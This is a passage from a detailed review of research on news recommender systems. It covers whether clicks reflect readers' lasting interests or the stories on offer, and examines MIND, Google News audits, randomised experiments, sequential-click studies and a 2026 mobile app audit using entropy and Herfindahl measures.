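Popularity can create a right-shift when big news breaks. On 2 November 2020, a week into the Die Presse study, there was a terrorist attack in Vienna, and the main article about it was by far the most read of the fortnight. Anonymous visitors to Die Presse mostly read popular articles, while subscribers usually stick to their own interests, which include stories that few others open. But during the attack, and during the announcement of a lockdown two days earlier, subscribers also turned to the most popular articles.

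A reader who opens the first report of an attack because everyone is talking about it will probably open the next day's report for the same reason. This adds to the right-shift even if the reader has no lasting interest in terrorism. Wu and colleagues found that over 84.5% of the stories in MIND appeared for less than two days, so a long-running event reaches readers as a series of new articles with similar headlines.

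Some headlines also appeal more than others to readers in general. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* draws on tests in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. In one test, 1.20% of the people who saw a headline about a superhero clicked on it, compared with 0.27% for another headline. The wording alone made this fourfold difference. A site that learns which headlines attract clicks and displays them prominently will get many clicks that are weak evidence of any reader's individual interests.

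### Varied slates and familiar clicks

Tan and colleagues also report that readers' history matters less when the slate is more varied. For this analysis they used only MIND slates of 10 to 15 stories and divided them into three bands by entropy: 1.2 to 2.0, 2.0 to 2.8, and 2.8 to 3.6. These values must be in bits, because with natural logarithms the entropy of 15 stories can't exceed 2.71. A slate spread evenly over 2^H categories has an entropy of H bits, so the low band corresponds to about two to four equally common categories, the middle band to four to seven, and the high band to seven to twelve.

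Clicked stories were less similar to readers' histories when entropy, a measure of variety, was higher. The gap between clicked and unclicked stories, measured by Wasserstein distance, was also smaller. The researchers got consistent results when they measured variety by the average distance between the stories' embeddings instead.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if reshaping a pile of sand, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. For two samples of equal size, it is calculated by sorting both, pairing their values in order and averaging the differences. If the unclicked stories score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the clicked ones 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the distance is 0.3. For samples of different sizes, it is the area between the two cumulative curves.

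Tan and colleagues treat a large distance as a sign that history strongly influences clicks, and a small one as a sign that readers are responding to the stories in front of them. By this interpretation, variety weakens the influence of past interests. But the distance depends on the stories on offer as well as on the reader, so it can shrink even when the reader's behaviour hasn't changed.

To see how, take a reader who opens one story per slate, with a probability proportional to exp(3 × similarity). This is a standard way to model choice, and the number 3 sets how strongly the reader prefers familiar stories. A story with a similarity of 0.8 gets a weight of 11.0 and one with 0.2 gets 1.8, so the first is about six times as likely to be opened. The table shows what the same reader does with three invented slates. (The gaps are calculated before rounding.)

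| Similarity of the four stories | Chance of a click on each | Clicked average | Unclicked average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 47%, 35%, 10%, 8% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.0 | 47%, 35%, 10%, 8% | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 33%, 24%, 24%, 18% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

In these examples the Wasserstein distance equals the gap between the averages, because the clicked distribution lies to the right of the unclicked one throughout. Between the first and third slates, the clicked average falls by more than half and the distance almost disappears. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern, but here it appears even though the reader's rule and preference stay the same.

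In the middle row, lowering every similarity by 0.2 lowers the clicked average by 0.2 but leaves the gap unchanged. The gap shrinks only when the stories become more alike in how well they match the reader's history, because even a strong preference has little effect when all the options are about equally familiar.

Real slates could easily behave this way. Most people in the study concentrated their clicks on two to four categories. When a slate covers seven to twelve categories, few of its stories can match those interests, and the rest are all about equally unfamiliar. Suppose a slate has 12 stories, and the matching ones have a similarity of 0.7 and the others 0.3. The gap for the reader in the table is then 0.13 when four stories match and 0.06 when only one does. It is zero if all 12 match, so variety doesn't always reduce the gap.

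Tan and colleagues write that the similarity between slates and histories fell overall as variety rose, so the stories on offer were already further from readers' past reading before anyone chose among them. To test whether preferences also weakened, they could estimate the strength of the preference (the 3 in the example) separately for each entropy band. A lower estimate for varied slates would support their interpretation, and a constant one would mean that the slates explain the result.

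The three bands may also contain different kinds of readers. Readers with broad interests have lower median similarities, and they probably get more varied slates too, if Microsoft's recommender matches stories to their interests. Comparing each reader's varied slates with the same reader's narrower ones would remove this problem.

The robots' similarity scores stayed about the same whatever the entropy of the slate, and the researchers infer that the decline in MIND comes from human behaviour. But the stable scores don't show why the decline happens, because robots that click at random lack the concentrated history that makes it possible. A robot's history is a random sample of what Google had offered it, so a slate with many categories is no less similar to that history than a slate with few, whereas a football fan's history is concentrated on football, so a varied slate is less similar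 to it.

Whichever explanation is right, a site that offers more varied recommendations can expect its readers to open stories less like their past reading, without having to change their tastes.

### What Google News offers different people

Tan and colleagues could also have used the robots' records to test whether Google tailors its slates to the account. If it does, each robot's slates should resemble its own history more than the histories of the other 35 robots. They don't report this comparison. Earlier researchers did study this question, mostly by changing an account's profile or comparing different people's accounts, and then looking at what Google returned.

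One of the earliest audits, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), covered ordinary searches. Personalisation changed 11.7% of the results on Google and 15.8% on Bing, mainly according to location and whether the user was logged in. Test and control accounts received almost exactly the same news links in the same order, whatever their search history, so the researchers inferred that the two companies personalised news only on their dedicated news sites.

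Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018), in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*, examined the German edition of Google News. At the time, Google described its headlines as "selected by computer algorithms based on your past activity on Google". One study tested explicit personalisation, in which users state their preferences, and another tested implicit personalisation, in which the system infers them from behaviour. The researchers found that implicit personalisation had only small effects on the variety of content, and they found no other support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. But Google News over-represented some outlets, including Focus Online and Die Welt, and under-represented others with large audiences, such as Bild.

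Studies in the United States and Britain had similar results. Nechushtai and Lewis compared what Google News recommended to liberals and conservatives shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, and found that the sources were virtually identical. Nearly half of the results came from five organisations, according to *Google News and Machine Gatekeepers*, which reports a similar British study. On 20 March 2019, 78 people searched Google News from their own accounts for "Theresa May", "Jeremy Corbyn", "People's Vote" and "Immigration", and submitted the first five articles for each. The researchers found little personalisation and a strong presence of long-established news brands, but participants who described themselves as right-wing were more likely to see unfavourable stories about immigration and about a left-wing politician.

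One experiment, *No Filter Bubbles?*, did find a noticeable effect. It compared articles collected from news aggregators using personalised and non-personalised profiles, and estimated that personalisation changed the diversity of the news by 8 to 12%. Overall, though, the audits found much less tailoring than critics expected. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, concludes that the echo chamber "failed to materialize" in numerous studies of Google News, Facebook and Apple News. The audits more consistently found that a few sources supplied a large share of the stories. According to the review, three sources supplied 35% of the stories in one Google News study and 45% of the "Trending Stories" in Apple News.

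These audits support Tan and colleagues' conclusion better than Tan and colleagues' own experiment does. If a site shows nearly the same stories to everybody, then differences in what people read must come mostly from the readers. But most of the audits date from 2019 or before, and several covered search results rather than the "For You" page that the robots used in 2023. They also provide no evidence about Microsoft News, where the shift to the right appeared.

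An audit can be more realistic if the robots start with the history of an actual person. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, did this with the recorded viewing of 125 people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person they ran four robots:

1. All four watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so YouTube had the same information about each of them.
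2. One robot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three chose their next 60 by a fixed rule. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

The robots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos, on average, than the robot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist channels and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect.

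This design can show whether the reader or the recommender is the cause, which the random-clicking robots on Google News could not do. If the recommender had pushed people towards partisan videos, the three rule-following robots would have ended up with more of them than the copy. A news version could load a real reader's click history into several accounts, then compare the stories recommended to them with those recommended to accounts with a different history.

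Even so, people had chosen the copied videos partly from YouTube's recommendations, so some of what the researchers count as preference may be the effect of earlier suggestions. News histories have the same problem. A reader might always open the top story, whatever its topic. If the top story on the first day is about football, a content-based recommender will put football at the top on the second day, and the reader will open that too. After a month the history is full of football, and every story the reader clicks resembles it more closely than the unclicked stories do. A researcher could conclude from the log that the reader prefers football, when the reader was only opening whatever came first.

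*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) also describes this loop as a central difficulty for audits, because the recommender responds to a history that its own recommendations helped produce. The researchers propose replacing rule-following robots with AI agents that act out a persona, so an auditor can change one attribute, such as age or political leaning, and see how the feed changes. Such agents could measure how a recommender treats different kinds of people more cheaply than a panel of volunteers. They can't show what real readers prefer, since an agent's clicks come from its instructions and its model.

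### Randomising what real readers see

Tan and colleagues had robots click at random on stories that Google chose. A better test of what causes the right-shift would show people randomly chosen stories and let them decide which to click.

Yahoo ran something close to this in November 2009. Its front page had a panel with one large featured story, which software chose from about 20 articles that editors had selected. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a "random bucket" of visitors for whom the software picked the featured story at random. Each article had the same chance of being shown to any of these visitors, in the same place and at the same size. In ten days this produced about 40 million records of visits and clicks.

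Li and colleagues used such data to compare recommenders without running them live. For each logged visit, they checked which article the recommender would have shown and kept the visit only if the randomly chosen article was the same. With 20 articles, this keeps about one visit in 20. On data from May 2009, a recommender that used information about the visitor got about 4% more clicks per visit than one that treated all visitors alike. Neither was finely tuned, but the small difference suggests that articles' general appeal accounted for most of what could be predicted about clicks on that panel.

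They didn't measure how closely each story matched the visitor's past reading, but the same design would allow it. Suppose a site shows one football story, at random and always in the same place, to 1,000 people who often read about football and to 1,000 who don't. If 60 of the first group and 20 of the second open it, the click rates are 6% and 2%. Position, the story's general popularity and the quality of its headline can't explain the difference, because both groups saw the same story in the same place. Repeating this for thousands of stories would show how much more often people open a story when it resembles their past reading, which is the effect size missing from the MIND analysis.

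Publishers may be reluctant to fill a whole page at random, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could be too much to ask where it would annoy users. A site could instead reserve one place for random stories, or keep its usual selection and shuffle the order. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, randomly shuffled some of ten million recommendations for academic articles and found a strong relationship between an article's rank and whether people clicked on it. An even gentler method, tested on an academic search engine in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, randomly swaps neighbouring results. Each item in a pair then appears above the other about half the time, so a difference in clicks reflects the items and not their positions.

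Shuffling removes position bias, but the recommender still chooses which stories appear. Random insertion can test both whether people prefer the more familiar stories in a slate and how they would respond to stories the recommender never offers them, while shuffling can test only their preferences within the slate.

*DebiasGAN* (Wu, Wu and Huang, 2021) trained recommenders on ordinary logs from a commercial news platform and tested them on a month of clicks on randomly ordered lists. Six established models that match new stories to a reader's click history had AUCs between 60.1 and 61.7, where random guessing scores 50. The paper's own model, which was designed to correct for position, reached 63.4. So click histories probably help to predict what people open even when stories appear in random order. The test didn't include a model that ignored the reader's history, so some of this accuracy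 may come from subjects that appeal to nearly everyone.

The readers in that test had built up their histories on pages with an ordinary ranking, so the recommender may already have influenced their tastes. Separating the tastes people bring to a site from those the site encourages would take a longer experiment, in which some readers saw randomly chosen stories from their first visit onward and researchers compared their later choices with everyone else's.

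## Consecutive clicks on Microsoft News: do readers choose similar stories in a row?

Readers mostly don't choose similar stories in a row. In *Is News Recommendation a Sequential Recommendation Task?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) used the same Microsoft News log that shows the right-shift. They found that two stories a reader opened one after the other were slightly less likely to share a topic than two clicked stories picked at random, and concluded that news readers want variety from one click to the next. Their result is compatible with the right-shift, because a reader can have lasting interests and still move among them. It is weaker evidence that readers seek variety, because the way a site fills its pages could produce the same figures.

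### Pairs of clicks

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had also built MIND, were questioning a habit among designers of news recommenders. Many designers use sequential models, which also power recommendations in online shops. These models assume that a person's next choice will resemble the last few. To see whether this holds for news, the researchers compared adjacent clicks with random pairs of clicks:

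| | Adjacent clicks | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic category | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| Same named entity | 0.04% | 0.11% |

A named entity is a person, organisation or place mentioned in the text. The researchers report similar patterns in a second log, from a commercial news platform, but give no figures.

The paper concludes that adjacent clicks "tend to be diverse rather than similar", but random pairs are almost as diverse, since 92.1% of them differ in category, compared with 92.8% of adjacent pairs. The proportional gap is much larger for entities, but matches are very rare, at about one in 2,500 adjacent pairs and one in 900 random pairs. These two entity figures may also not be comparable. The paper counts adjacent stories that "mention the same entities", which could mean that all the entities must match, while random pairs need only "share at least one".

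The paper doesn't specify whether it used MIND's broad categories or its subcategories. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a gallery of PGA Tour winners, filed under sports and then golf. The 7.9% figure suggests subcategories, because it looks too low for broad categories. By Vrijenhoek's count for one day of the log, news made up 27.9% of the stories in readers' histories, sport 14.2% and lifestyle 10.5%. Two stories drawn at random from this mix would share a broad category about 13% of the time (the sum of the squared shares, 0.279² + 0.142² + 0.105² and so on). Two clicks by the same reader should match more often than that, because readers have favourite subjects. A rate of 7.9% is plausible for subcategories, which split news into US news, politics, world news and others. If the paper used subcategories, a reader who goes from golf to football has changed topic by its measure.

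The paper also doesn't specify whether a random pair comes from one reader or two. Pairs from the same reader are the right comparison because they hold the reader's tastes constant and change only the order.

### Variety that comes from the page

The MIND dataset has about 24.2 million clicks in 15.8 million impressions, so at least a third of the clicks followed another click on the same page. Readers can only click on stories the page shows them, so if Microsoft's system fills each page with stories on many subjects, two clicks on one page will seldom be on the same subject, even if the reader would prefer similar stories.

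Consecutive clicks can share a subject less often than random pairs from the same reader's history, even if the reader has no taste for variety. Suppose a site always shows one story on each of ten subjects, and a reader opens two at random on every visit. The two clicks within a visit never share a subject, while the last click of one visit and the first click of the next share one 10% of the time. Adjacent clicks alternate between these two cases, so they match 5% of the time overall, compared with nearly 10% for random pairs from a long history.

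A limited supply of stories can have the same effect. Higley and colleagues, who run the POPROX newsletter, expect its small pool of articles to make it hard for subscribers to read much about any one topic. If an issue has only one golf story, for example, a reader who opens it has to choose a different topic for the next click.

The adjacency figures use clicks alone, so they can't separate these effects from readers' own choices.

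### Does the order of past clicks help to predict the next one?

Wu and colleagues also tested the idea with recommenders. If the latest clicks best predict the next one, a model that uses the order of clicks should do worse when that order is scrambled. They trained several models on MIND with the click history in its true order, reversed, and randomly shuffled. The table gives each model's AUC, the percentage of pairs of one clicked and one unclicked story that it ranks correctly.

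| Model | True order | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 68.43 | 68.49 | 68.76 |
| DAN | 67.96 | 67.99 | 68.30 |
| NRMS with click positions added | 68.13 | 68.15 | 68.20 |
| NRMS, each click compared only with earlier ones | 67.67 | 67.71 | 68.06 |

LSTUR processes clicks one at a time with a type of network that usually gives the latest ones the most influence. Reversing the history gives that influence to the oldest clicks instead, but accuracy didn't fall, and shuffling the history raised it slightly. The original NRMS, which doesn't use click order, scored 68.22, higher than either version that used order. Results were similar on the second log, one million impressions from October 2020 to January 2021, except that shuffling made no real difference to NRMS with positions.

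The gains from shuffling are small. For LSTUR, 0.33 points means 33 more correctly ranked pairs in every 10,000. Each figure is an average of five runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so it is safer to conclude only that order didn't help.

Microsoft's histories stop before the test week begins, so on the last day of that week the "latest" click is at least six days old. If the researchers used the histories as released, they were comparing clicks from about a week ago with clicks from several weeks ago. That is a good way to test whether readers' interests changed over the autumn of 2019, and they seem to have changed little, but it can't show what readers want a minute after finishing a story.

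The most recent retest had a similar result, with slightly lower scores when the model used the order of clicks. In *LSNR*, Vos, Yates and de Rijke (2026) built a recommender that represents each reader as a weighted list of words, and tested it on small versions of MIND and of EB-NeRD, the Danish dataset. They measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when clicked stories rank near the top. Giving recent clicks more weight scored 0.3990 on MIND and 0.5048 on EB-NeRD, against 0.4020 and 0.5082 for a plain average of all clicks. Adding each click's position to the model lowered its score from 0.4234 to 0.4086 on MIND and from 0.5200 to 0.5120 on EB-NeRD.

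Vos and colleagues take this to mean that order information "actively hurts", but another of their results makes that doubtful. When they cut histories down to a single click, which leaves no order to use, adding positions still lowered the score, by 0.0044 on MIND and 0.0105 on EB-NeRD. The whole loss on the Danish EB-NeRD data could therefore come from how the larger model trained. The retest supports the weaker claim that order doesn't help, in a second language and with a different kind of model.

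This may not be specific to news. *Rethinking Positional Encoding and Interaction Granularity for CTR Prediction* (2026) reports that the usual ways of adding positions to a model don't consistently improve click prediction on four public datasets, but that grouping past actions by how recent they were at prediction time did help. Order may therefore contain some information that the standard methods miss, so it is weak evidence that readers seek novelty when a model doesn't benefit from order.

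### TempRec and the penalty for recent topics

Wu and colleagues then built a recommender called TempRec around the idea of short-run variety. It calculates two scores for each candidate story. One, *g*, measures how well the story matches everything the reader has clicked, and the other, *r*, how well it matches the last three clicks. The final score is

score = g − max(w, 0) × r

where the model learns the weight *w* from the data. It settled at 0.075 on MIND and 0.083 on the commercial log.

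In an invented example, a reader with a long-standing interest in football has just read three football stories. A new football story has g = 2.0 and r = 3.0, and a recipe has g = 1.9 and r = 0.5. Based on the whole history, the football story ranks first. With the penalty, it gets 2.0 − 0.075 × 3.0 = 1.78 and the recipe gets 1.9 − 0.075 × 0.5 = 1.86, so the recipe ranks first.

Adding this penalty to LSTUR, DAN and NRMS produced statistically significant improvements on both logs. The researchers infer that readers are slightly less likely to click on a story if it resembles those they clicked on very recently.

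TempRec can penalise similarity to recent clicks or ignore it, but it can't reward it, because the term max(w, 0) turns any negative weight into zero. This limit probably didn't create the effect, because the weight should have dropped to zero if readers had preferred similar stories. A version without the limit would have been a fairer test.

A bigger problem is that the last three clicks count twice, once in *g* and again in *r*, so a negative *w* term doesn't by itself mean that readers avoid what they have just read. If both scores were plain averages over the clicks they cover, each click would have a weight of 0.1 in *g* for a reader with ten past clicks, the median in MIND. The penalty would take 0.075 / 3 = 0.025 off each of the last three, leaving them a net weight of 0.075. A story that resembles a recent click would still gain from the resemblance, but only three quarters as much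 as one that resembles an older click. The net weight would be negative only for readers with more than 40 past clicks. TempRec uses learned weights instead of plain averages, so the real figures will differ.

### How one reader can fit both findings

The two studies used the same log but measured different things. Tan and colleagues compared the stories readers clicked with those they passed over, and used embeddings to measure each story's similarity to the reader's whole history. Embeddings treat stories on related subjects as partly similar. Wu and colleagues compared adjacent clicks with random pairs of clicks, and counted only exact matches of category or entity.

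A hypothetical reader clicks on stories about golf, football and tennis in rotation. After nine clicks, the history has three stories on each sport. The next slate has one story on each sport, plus one each on politics, food and cars, and the reader opens the golf story. In this example, two stories on the same sport have a similarity of 0.8, two stories on different sports 0.6, and a sports story and a non-sports story 0.3.

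| | Maximum similarity to history | Median similarity to history |
|---|---|---|
| Golf story (clicked) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average of the five unclicked stories | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The clicked story scores higher on both measures, which is the right-shift. But no two adjacent clicks share a subcategory, while 9 of the 36 pairs in the history (25%) do. This reader therefore counts as sticking to familiar stories under Tan and colleagues' method but as seeking variety under Wu and colleagues' method.

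The example shows that short-run variety is only weak evidence against a filter bubble. This reader changes topic with every click but reads only sport. A recommender that detected this pattern could offer tennis after football without bringing the reader any closer to politics.

The time scales differ as well. In the Norwegian Adressa log, Tan and colleagues found that consecutive actions in one visit were mostly less than 100 seconds apart, and they saw similar patterns in MIND. A reader may well want a change of subject after 100 seconds and return to the first subject the next morning.

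### Older evidence from newspaper sites

Earlier studies of newspaper readers found the opposite, that people tend to stay on one topic. Makhortykh, de Vreese and colleagues (2020), in *We are what we click*, analysed clicks from June to August 2018 on the sites of two Dutch newspapers, the tabloid AD and the quality daily Trouw. They treated clicks less than 15 minutes apart as one session, sorted stories into 14 topics, and calculated how often readers stayed with each topic or moved to another. At AD, 55% of sessions consisted of one story, as did 74% at Trouw. In the rest, readers often stayed with the same topic, especially sport. Trouw's readers also stayed with politics and economics, and AD's with society news, which included celebrities and lifestyle. Makhortykh and colleagues note that a 2014 study of a German news portal had found the same tendency and called it "loyalty".

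The researchers describe these sites as non-personalised, so personalised recommendations didn't cause the runs. But the results conflict with Wu and colleagues' less than they seem to. The researchers used only 14 topics and counted all sport as one, so a reader who rotated among golf, football and tennis would appear to stick to a single topic.

The Dutch study also used a different baseline, comparing how often each topic followed itself with that topic's share of clicks across all readers. If half the clicks came from readers who open only sport and half from readers who open only politics, sport would follow sport every time, against an expected 50%, even though nobody's next click depends on their last one. This measure therefore can't distinguish lasting taste from short-run repetition. Comparing adjacent clicks with other pairs of clicks by the same reader would separate the two.

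Finally, the Dutch logs include runs of sports stories from readers who follow links from one match report to the next. MIND's front-page log doesn't include these runs.

### Tired readers and changing interests

Short-run variety could have several causes, which researchers have studied unevenly. One is fatigue, which *Research Progress of News Recommendation Methods* (2020), a review, defines as loss of interest in items that a system recommends repeatedly. The review says that readers tire of stories like those they have read before, but that few researchers have built this into a news recommender. *Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey covering many kinds of product, found only five papers that tried to model fatigue from records of what people were shown, all of which used fixed rules or formulas that were the same for every user. The clearest evidence comes from video,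 where *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) reports signs of fatigue when people watch similar videos repeatedly. News might differ, since a second report on an election is more likely to contain new information than a second video of the same trick.

Stories also go out of date at different speeds. *Is This News Still Interesting to You?* (2025) measured how long stories in Adressa kept attracting clicks and found large differences between topics and between readers. If golf stories go out of date within hours while stories about a political scandal stay current for days, a golf fan who has run out of new golf stories by the afternoon will seem to have lost interest in golf.

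Interests may also drift over months. A 2017 study summarised by Makhortykh and colleagues found that readers' topic preferences at one news outlet changed over time. MIND covers only six weeks, which is probably too short to show much drift, so the stability that Wu and colleagues inferred from their reversed histories may not last a year.

Researchers could still use MIND to study the narrower question of what readers want next. They could take pairs of stories from the same slate that match a reader's whole history equally well, but of which only one resembles the reader's last click. If readers like a change, they should open the other story more than half the time. If the cause is fatigue, that preference should weaken as more hours pass since the last click. If readers switch only because the page offers few similar stories, they should show no preference, because both stories were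 available.

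## A mobile news app in 2026: stated interests, recommended stories and clicks compared

Microsoft's log shows which stories people opened and ignored on a page, but not what they say they want to read or what they open in other parts of a site. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) combines readers' stated interests, recommendations and clicks for one mobile news app. On days when the app's log includes a recommendation list for a reader, only about one click in nine went to a story on that list. Readers' clicks were also less varied than their recommendations, but much of that difference comes from comparing a few clicks with many recommendations. The rest can't be attributed to readers' choices, because most of their clicks were on headline sections, and the log doesn't record which stories those sections showed.

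### Three records of the same reader

The audit covers January to June 2026 and includes 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended stories and 17,512 clicks. Park distinguishes between the interests readers state in their profiles, the stories the app recommends, and the stories readers open.

Stated interests, recommended stories and clicks can differ, so one may be a poor substitute for another. Suppose a reader chooses science as an interest and gets a list full of science stories every morning, but opens only football stories from the headlines. A company that checked its recommendations only against profiles would conclude that they suited this reader.

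Few researchers have been able to compare readers' stated interests with the stories recommended to them and the stories they click. Higley and colleagues found no public news dataset that includes stated interests, and no research paper on news recommendation that uses them. Their own newsletter, POPROX, asks subscribers to rate their interest in 14 topics.

The app in Park's audit requires new users to choose categories and sources. They can change these later, but the app stores only their current choices. A reader who added sport in June, after months of opening sports stories, would count as having stated an interest in sport all along. This could make stated interests look better at predicting clicks than they are.

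### Stated interests and clicks

Of the 1,583 users, 698 had both a profile and at least one click that Park could match to an article. For 77.2% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. That sounds high, but two chance models also score well:

- In the first, Park shuffled the sets of interests among users, so that each person's clicks faced a stranger's interests. The top category matched for 61.5%.
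- In the second, each user got a random set of the same size, in which popular categories were more likely to appear. The top category matched for 54.8%.

The match expected by chance is this high because readers' tastes overlap. One category drew 69% of all clicks in the app, so a stranger who had chosen it would match many other readers. A reader's own interests close about 41% of the gap between a stranger's match and a perfect one.

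Park also compared stated interests with each user's three most-clicked categories, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.228, compared with 0.161 and 0.137 under the two chance models.

A reader's Jaccard index can be low even when every click matches their stated interests. A reader who states six interests, including politics, and makes only a few clicks, all on politics, scores 1/6, or 0.17. Such short click histories are common in the app, where 396 of the 698 users made fewer than five clicks in six months. Among users with at least five clicks, the average index was 0.300.

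Park then trained models to identify the users whose clicks matched their interests poorly. Given one such user and one other, the best model identified the poorly matched user 86% of the time, but only 70% of the time among users with five or more clicks. The worst-matched third of users had a median of two clicks, compared with eight for the best-matched third. So some of the apparent gap between what people want and what they read comes from having too few clicks per user.

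Some of the gap is probably real. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources with low reliability ratings. The participants blamed social media ranking, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. The researchers chose people who showed this gap, so the interviews don't measure how common it is, and people may be wrong about why they click. But the interviews do suggest that comparing news categories can miss differences in quality. A careful report on a budget and gossip about a minister may both count as politics, so a reader's clicks can match a stated interest in politics even when the stories aren't what the reader wanted.

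### How many clicks come through recommendations

For 11,440 clicks, Park had a recommendation list for the same reader on the same day. The clicked story was on that list 11.3% of the time.

To estimate the rate expected by chance, Park pooled all the stories the app had recommended to anyone that day. If a reader's list had 20 stories and the pool had 100, a clicked story from the pool had a 20% chance of being on the list, and a clicked story from outside the pool had none. Averaged over all the clicks, the expected rate was 9.1%. The observed rate differed from this by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 4.4), or about 250 clicks in six months.

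The personal lists also did only slightly better than a list that ignored the reader's tastes would have. If the app had given everyone the stories it recommended most often to other users that day, the rate would have been 9.5%.

The first five recommendations did better relative to chance than the first 20. They included the clicked story 5.0% of the time, 1.47 times the 3.4% expected by chance, while the ratio for the first 20 was 1.28. The log doesn't show whether this is because the app is good at choosing its top few stories or because readers mostly look at the top of the list.

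Most clicks came from elsewhere in the app:

| Where the reader opened the story | Share of clicks | Story also in that day's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Headline sections | 65.4% | 10.05% |
| Category pages | 14.0% | 17.93% |
| Home page or feed | 9.3% | 12.19% |
| Newsroom section | 7.0% | 9.05% |
| Article pages | 4.1% | 8.10% |

The last column shows why 11.3% could be much higher than the share of clicks that readers made from the recommendation list. A story can appear both on the list and among the headlines, and a click on it from the headlines still counts as a match.

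Software may influence more than 11.3% of clicks. Park doesn't say how the app chooses stories for its headline sections. If it tailors them to each reader, personalisation could affect most clicks without being recorded in the recommendation log.

Clicks on recommended stories may not add to the total number of clicks. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a Google News test, published in 2010, in which an improved recommender raised the click rate on recommended stories by 30%. The click rate for the whole site didn't increase, so the recommendations had apparently drawn clicks away from other parts of the page.

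### Why a few clicks look narrow

In the pooled data, the recommendations look far more varied than the clicks. The largest category made up 37% of recommended stories but 69% of clicked ones. Category entropy was 0.835 for recommendations and 0.540 for clicks. These scores run from 0 to 1 because Park divides entropy by the maximum possible for the number of categories present.

Pooled figures mostly describe the heaviest readers. If all the matched clicks came from the 698 users with profiles, then the 175 users with ten or more clicks made at least 84% of them. Averaging over users gives everyone equal weight, and Park found a similar gap of 0.288 that way. But this average is flawed too, because a small number of clicks looks narrow by chance.

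Suppose the app recommends 20 stories to a reader, five each on politics, sport, health and culture. The list has an entropy score of 1. The reader likes all four subjects equally and opens stories at random. After one click, the entropy score of the reader's clicks is 0, because one story can cover only one category. After two clicks, the score is 0 if both stories are in the same category, which has a 4 in 19 chance, and 1 otherwise, so it averages 0.79. A researcher who compared the clicks with the list would conclude that the reader preferred a narrower range of news than the app recommended, even though the reader had no preference among the subjects.

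Park corrects for this by matching counts. For each user, a program randomly draws as many recommended stories as the user made clicks, calculates the entropy of this smaller set, and repeats the draw 300 times. In the example, the entropy of two randomly drawn recommendations would also average 0.79, so the false gap would disappear.

After count matching, the gap was 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.054) among the 284 users with at least five clicks, and 0.010, practically zero, among users with at least ten. Count matching doesn't explain all of the fall from 0.288, because the earlier figure also includes users with fewer than five clicks, whose scores are the least reliable. Still, the large gap in the raw data is weak evidence of what readers prefer.

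Count matching works only if the items counted are comparable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, ran an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's site in autumn 2024. Some of them got an AI-written answer above the usual search results. These readers covered the equivalent of 5.58 equally common topics each, compared with 4.63 for the others. (An article could count towards several topics.) To check whether consuming more explained the difference, Lee and colleagues compared two randomly chosen items per reader, and the difference was about the same, at 0.96 topics.

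But an item could be either an article or an AI answer, and an answer drew on up to five articles. Two answers can therefore cover more topics than two articles, even if the reader is no more curious. When the researchers counted only the articles that people opened, they found no significant difference in how concentrated each person's reading was.

### The Herfindahl index and the gap that remains

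Park's entropy score can fail to show that a reader's choices have narrowed. The score adjusts for the number of categories present, so ten stories split evenly over two categories get the maximum score of 1, and so do ten stories in ten categories. A reader who picked only politics and sport from a list that covered ten subjects could seem to have lost no variety.

The Herfindahl index avoids this problem. It is the sum of the squared shares:

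H = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

where each p is the share of stories in one category. Ten stories split evenly over two categories give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and ten stories in ten categories give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Higher values mean more concentration, up to 1 when everything is in a single category.

Economists use the index to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. As Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019) explain in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, ecologists use the same formula for the diversity of species, and it gives the chance that two items, drawn at random and independently, belong to the same category. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally large categories that would produce it, which is 2 and 10 in the examples above.

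A small number of clicks inflates this index too. In the earlier example, the list of 20 stories has an index of 0.25, but the reader who clicks at random averages 0.61 after two clicks, 0.37 after five and 0.29 after ten. So Park matched the counts here as well, and reported the result for the 251 users with the fullest records, who had at least five clicks on two or more days, 20 recommended stories and two stated interests.

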